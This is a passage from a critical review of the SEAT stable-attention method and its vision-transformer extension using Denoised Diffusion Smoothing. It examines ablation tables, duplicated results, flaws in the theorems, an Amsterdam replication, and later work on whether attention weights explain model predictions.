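Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured by deleting words, without adding noise to the embeddings, so the noise radius should not affect them. Yet the vanilla BiLSTM's sufficiency on SST is 0.003 at a radius of 0.005, 0.255 at 0.01 and 0.0002 at 0.05. The paper's main table uses 0.255, the value least favourable to vanilla attention. The team computed both measures on only a sample of the data and gave no margins of error. The results under "IMDB", which make up a quarter of the main table, are the same as the appendix's results for Emotion, so it is unclear which dataset they come from.

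### Removing parts of the training objective

The team also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. They trained models with only the stability term, only the overlap term, or both, and treated vanilla attention as the version with neither. The table shows the results on SST with a noise radius of 0.01. The last column lists any rival method with exactly the same three figures in the appendix's main stability results for that encoder, dataset and radius.

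| Encoder | Terms | JSD | TVD | F1 | Same figures as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | Neither | 0.025 | 21.464 | 0.814 | |
| RNN | Stability | 0.017 | 1.966 | 0.804 | |
| RNN | Overlap | 8.21 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.997 | 0.782 | |
| RNN | Both | 6.98 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.275 | 0.813 | |
| BiLSTM | Neither | 0.059 | 20.398 | 0.809 | |
| BiLSTM | Stability | 0.033 | 1.214 | 0.802 | Word-AT |
| BiLSTM | Overlap | 0.030 | 1.745 | 0.779 | Attention-AT |
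| BiLSTM | Both | 0.028 | 1.095 | 0.801 | |
| BERT | Neither | 0.140 | 2.617 | 0.912 | |
| BERT | Stability | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.909 | |
| BERT | Overlap | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.907 | Attention-AT |
| BERT | Both | 2.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.028 | 0.909 | |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both terms are necessary, which is consistent with the RNN results. The overlap term accounts for nearly all of the fall in JSD, the stability term reduces TVD more, and F1 recovers when both are used.

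The results for the other encoders are much less informative. Three of the six single-term rows exactly match those of a rival method, and because the training methods differ, the matching rows can't be used as evidence about SEAT's terms. This leaves no usable single-term result for the BiLSTM. Its result with both terms is also in doubt, because the JSD is 0.028 here but 1.63 × 10⁻⁷ in the main stability results for the same setting. SEAT would roughly halve vanilla attention's JSD if the first figure is correct, and practically eliminate it if the second is. Vanilla BERT's JSD also differs, at 0.140 here and 0.004 in the main results.

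The team's explanation for the overlap term's effect, that JSD falls because SEAT inherits vanilla attention's top tokens, is also incomplete. A close copy of vanilla attention on every text would inherit its instability too, so the RNN's JSD would stay near 0.025. Something else must be keeping SEAT's weights stable, and the ablation does not identify it.

### Code and later results

AAAI's record of the paper by Hu and colleagues has no correction notice. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Hu and six co-authors again report greater stability with almost no loss of accuracy, this time for both SEAT and SEAT++, with the same three encoders. Largely the same team wrote this follow-up, so it is not independent confirmation.

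The kaustpradalab repository also has an option to run each of the five rival methods, which outside researchers could use to start checking the duplicated results. Repeating the synonym test would take little compute, because the BERT models in the original experiments trained for only four passes through at most 9,000 short texts.

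## The extension to images, its replication and the wider reception

SEAT limits how far a prediction moves when the attention weights change, but a heatmap can still change when the input does. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem for vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and use attention to combine them, much as a language model combines tokens.

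The team calls a model a Faithful Vision Transformer (FViT) if it meets two conditions for every image x and every altered image x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ R:

1. **Top-k robustness:** V_k(f(x′), f(x)) ≥ β. Here f(x) is the attention over the patches, and V_k is the top-k overlap from SEAT.
2. **Prediction robustness:** D(ȳ(x), ȳ(x′)) ≤ γ. Here ȳ(x) is the list of class probabilities, and D measures the difference between two such lists.

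The second condition is needed because two attention vectors can have the same leading patches and still produce different predictions. The team gives the example of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), where the last two entries are the largest in both vectors but their values differ a lot.

Both conditions compare the model with itself on two versions of an image, whereas SEAT compares its weights with vanilla attention's. An FViT therefore doesn't have to copy vanilla attention's instability. But without that comparison, the definition allows a model that gives every image the same heatmap and class probabilities. The team writes that an explanation should respond when important patches change, but neither condition requires this.

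### How Denoised Diffusion Smoothing works

To turn an ordinary ViT into an FViT, the team uses Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS). It leaves the ViT as it is and changes the images that go into it:

1. Add Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. The default is 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image.
2. Find the matching step of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise gradually. This is the step t at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ², where αₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion model's noise increases. Multiply the noisy image by √αₜ to put it on the scale that the diffusion model expects.
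3. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise.
4. Give the cleaned image to the original ViT, and record its attention and predicted class.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, average the attention vectors and count the votes for each class.

An attacker's change to an image is small and precisely chosen. Adding random noise masks much of that change, and the diffusion model then restores something close to the original image.

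Two practical details don't match this description. The team reports that the default noise corresponds to step 45 of 1,000, but under its own formula and noise schedule, step 45 has 2.5 to 5 times as much noise, depending on how pixel values are scaled. For the published heatmaps, the team dropped the lowest 10% of pixels in each noisy copy and then took the maximum over the copies, although its procedure for calculating a guaranteed radius uses the average.

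### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that, with enough noise, no change to the image of size R or less can break either FViT condition. The proof uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Adding noise in DDS turns x and x′ into two distributions over possible images, and the divergence between them is at most aR²/2σ², where a > 1 is a parameter of the measure. The diffusion model and the ViT, which are applied afterwards, cannot increase this divergence. Changing the winning class, or pushing too many patches out of the top k, would require the divergence to reach some minimum, so neither can happen if the noise keeps it below that minimum.

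Doubling the radius therefore requires doubling the noise. A stricter overlap requirement also needs more noise, or a smaller radius, because fewer displaced patches can violate it. But noise reduces accuracy. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, the ViT scored 85.2% without DDS, 84.8% with noise of 5/255 and 79.6% with 10/255.

The guaranteed radius is small. If 90% of the noisy copies are classified as one class and 5% as the runner-up, the predicted class is guaranteed not to change within a radius of about 1.25σ. If the average attention on three patches is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top patch is guaranteed to stay on top only within about 0.23σ. At the default noise, these radii are 0.039 and 0.007, measured as the Euclidean length of the change over the whole image. An attack that moves all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 has a length of about 12, which is about 300 times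 the larger radius. The team's experiments used attacks of up to this size, so the theorem does not cover their results, but they are evidence of how DDS performs in practice.

### The team's results under attack

In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs with projected gradient steps, the method that SEAT's training uses to find the worst perturbation. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They then compared DDS with five ways of drawing a heatmap. They combined DDS with the strongest of the five, Transformer Attribution, which uses attention weights together with gradients and relevance scores passed backwards through the network.

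With the ViT, classification accuracy under attack was 0.85 for DDS and 0.82 for the best baseline. The team scored the heatmaps by how well they matched human-drawn outlines of the main object. DDS labelled 76% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73% for Transformer Attribution alone. This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because if a model recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water.

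The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The five baselines are ways of explaining the same ViT, so they should not change its predictions, yet each has a different accuracy, from 0.78 to 0.82. The 0.85 under attack is also at least as high as the accuracy of DDS without an attack when the noise level is 5/255 or 10/255, on either side of the default.

The entries in this table also differ by near-constant amounts. DeiT and Swin, two other ViT designs, score 0.01 and 0.02 above the plain ViT on each measure. DDS is 0.03 above Transformer Attribution, and each baseline is 0.02 above the next, or 0.01 for classification accuracy. Only two of the 144 entries depart from this pattern.

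In an appendix table, the undefended ViT falls from 95.7% accuracy to zero under an attack of 8/255, while DDS keeps it at 83.0%. That is a much larger benefit than the three points in the main table, but the sample was probably tiny. Every percentage in the appendix table is a multiple of 1/47, which suggests 47 images. DiffPure, an earlier defence that also cleans images with a diffusion model, scored 80.9%, so DDS's lead over it would be a single image.

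The team also tested whether its guaranteed radius R was close to the real limit. Among images that the model classified correctly within R, attacks changed the class 23% of the time at 1.5R and 64% of the time at 2R. The team concluded that the bound is tight. The test covered only the predicted class, so it does not show how soon the top patches change. The results are also hard to reconcile with the appendix table, where most images kept their class under a change far larger than 2R, which is very small at the default noise. The attacks or the noise levels probably differed between the two tests.

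### The Amsterdam replication

Four researchers at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of this work in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025). Using the ViT and DeiT models, they reran the heatmap test on 4,276 ImageNet images. They also repeated a deletion test, which masks pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's accuracy, on 4,000 images. They left out Swin and two other image collections, COCO and Cityscapes. They did not rerun the comparison of 0.85 with 0.82 because the original paper never explained how the team had measured classification accuracy.

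The table shows their heatmap results for the ViT under attack. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over object and background. Mean average precision (mAP) scores the heatmap without a preset cut-off.

| Method | Pixel accuracy, original | Rerun | mIoU, original | Rerun | mAP, original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
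| Raw attention | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Rollout | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Transformer Attribution + DDS | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The replication confirmed the central finding. DDS improved Transformer Attribution on all three measures, and the gain in mIoU was larger than the original paper had reported. Without an attack, Transformer Attribution labels about 80% of pixels correctly, so DDS recovered roughly half of the pixel accuracy lost to the attack. The methods also ranked in broadly the same order on the deletion test as in the original paper.

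The baselines did not reproduce as well. LRP's mIoU was 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the even steps between methods were gone.

Kurek and colleagues then added DDS to the other heatmap methods, a test that matters more for the dispute over attention. With raw attention weights, mIoU rose from 0.43 to 0.46 in the ViT but fell from 0.44 to 0.38 in DeiT. With Transformer Attribution in DeiT, it rose from 0.46 to 0.60. So DDS reliably helped a method that adds gradients and relevance scores to attention, but its effect on attention weights alone was mixed.

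The original team described DDS as fast and promising for large-scale use, at about 0.32 seconds per noisy copy of an image. Its paper also suggests repeating the process as many as 100,000 times, which would take nearly nine hours per image at that speed. Kurek and colleagues used only two copies in these tests, following the team's demonstration code. Even so, DDS lengthened a ViT run with Transformer Attribution from 56 minutes to about ten hours and raised its energy use from 0.96 to 4.6 megajoules. With raw attention, energy use rose from 0.36 to 6.0 megajoules. Part of the increase came from code that cleaned one image at a time and left the processor partly idle. Kurek and colleagues rejected the claim that DDS is efficient, given that it raised pixel accuracy by only a few points.

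Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample to a supporting theorem, which states that the predicted class can't change if γ is at or below a certain limit. The theorem fails only at the limit itself, where the two leading classes can tie. Replacing "at or below" with "below" fixes it.

Their criticism of the main theorem is more serious. The proof relies on "utility robustness", a term the paper never defines, and the theorem omits a bound that the proof needs to keep the predicted class fixed. One step also minimizes divergence over attention vectors that preserve the required overlap, when it should use those that violate it. As printed, the minimum is zero, because a vector overlaps perfectly with itself. This may be a misprint, since the rest of the proof does count displaced patches.

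Kurek and colleagues judged the proof insufficient and replaced it with one that uses an earlier result by Liu and colleagues. Their version contains a misprint, requiring σ² to be at most a certain value when their derivation shows that it must be greater. With that corrected, the general approach still works, but the original formula for the guaranteed radius still needs a sound proof.

The replication team also objected to the word "faithful", because the FViT definition covers only stability, and preferred the name "robust ViT". They cited a standard of proximity, connectedness and stability, which they called broadly accepted. The paper they cite for it is about counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output, so it is an odd standard for heatmaps. The objection holds without it, since a model that gives the same heatmap for every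 input can be stable without being faithful.

When Kurek and colleagues emailed the original authors in January, the authors replied that the public code was out of date and that they would soon release the version used for the paper. The replicators never received it. They wrote again in April to ask for the code and a meeting, and had no answer by the time they published.

### Follow-up work by the team

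Hu and various co-authors have applied the same ideas to other fields, including graph neural networks and traffic forecasting. Two of these projects have detailed results.

*SATO* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is about models that turn a written description into a moving human figure. Hu is the only SEAT author on the paper. These models often produce the wrong movement when someone rewords the description, for example by writing "human" instead of "man". *SATO* uses SEAT's top-k overlap, but requires the new attention before a disturbance to overlap with the new attention after it, rather than with vanilla attention. This change removes a conflict in SEAT's definition.

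They measured output quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated movements resemble real ones. FID fell from 1.754 to 0.155 on reworded descriptions and rose slightly, from 0.141 to 0.157, on the original ones. Human raters judged 75.5% of movements from reworded text correct, up from 41.5%.

It is less clear that stable attention caused SATO's improvement. The divergence between attention weights before and after rewording fell only from 0.228 to 0.188. Chen and colleagues also trained the original model on reworded descriptions. This left the divergence at 0.228 but cut FID on reworded text to 0.395, a drop 85% as large as SATO's. Steadier attention may account for some of the remaining 15%. SATO's divergence of 0.188 also contrasts with SEAT's synonym results, where the printed divergences were close to zero.

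The medical follow-up, *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), uses DDS. It explains a diagnosis with scores for concepts that a doctor would recognise, instead of highlighting patches. It cites SEAT for the general problem of unstable explanations and restates both FViT theorems in the form that the Amsterdam group disputed.

Under an attack of 10/255 on images of skin lesions, DDS raised accuracy from 95.3% to 97.2%. The attack changed the concept scores by 17% of their overall size with DDS, compared with 46% without it. On lung scans for Covid-19, the change was still 71% with DDS, compared with 89% without it. These figures measure the change across all the scores, so they do not directly test whether the top concepts stay the same, as the definition requires.

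Stability also can't guarantee that the model relies on its concepts. To preserve accuracy, the final layer receives both the concept scores and the image features from which the model calculates them. Because each concept score is a weighted sum of those features, and the final layer takes another weighted sum, the model could make the same predictions without the concept scores if the weights on the features were adjusted. Two versions of the model could therefore agree on every diagnosis while one relied heavily on the concepts and the other ignored them, much like the interchangeable attention weights in the 2019 dispute.

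In the FViT paper's impact statement, Hu and colleagues note that vision transformers are a major part of models that handle both images and text. They write that DDS could make those models harder to manipulate and so promote alignment and safety, even "contributing to the trustworthiness and superalignment of emergent superintelligences". Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. The paper's experiments cover image classification and segmentation, and they don't measure alignment or test models that handle both images and text.

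### The attention dispute since SEAT

The Amsterdam replication is the most thorough examination of this research from outside the team, and it deals with images. It does not cite SEAT. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does not cite SEAT either, although it reviews the dispute that SEAT was meant to help settle. Both papers address closely related questions, but two papers are too few to judge how widely other researchers have used SEAT.

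Lopardo and colleagues report that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support, since both have relied mainly on experiments. They also cite a 2022 survey by Bibal and colleagues, who concluded that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. For example, attention seems more informative about grammar.

Lopardo and colleagues analysed a text classifier small enough to solve on paper, with one layer of attention followed by a linear layer. They derived formulas for two other kinds of explanation, the gradient and LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Both formulas multiply a word's attention weight by what the later parts of the network do with that word. If the final layer cancels a word's contribution, as with "quite" in the three-token example, LIME correctly gives that word's attention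 weight no importance.

Attention weights also can't be negative, so they don't distinguish a word that counts for a prediction from one that counts against it. In one of the paper's examples, the average attention is highest on "popular", while the gradient methods and LIME rank "questionable" highest. Lopardo and colleagues, like Bastings and Filippova, prefer these other methods, though they add that no method is entirely satisfactory and that their results may not hold for deeper networks.

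Their objection also applies to SEAT, because its attention weights pass through a final layer in the same way. Making the weights stable does not reveal what that layer does with each word.
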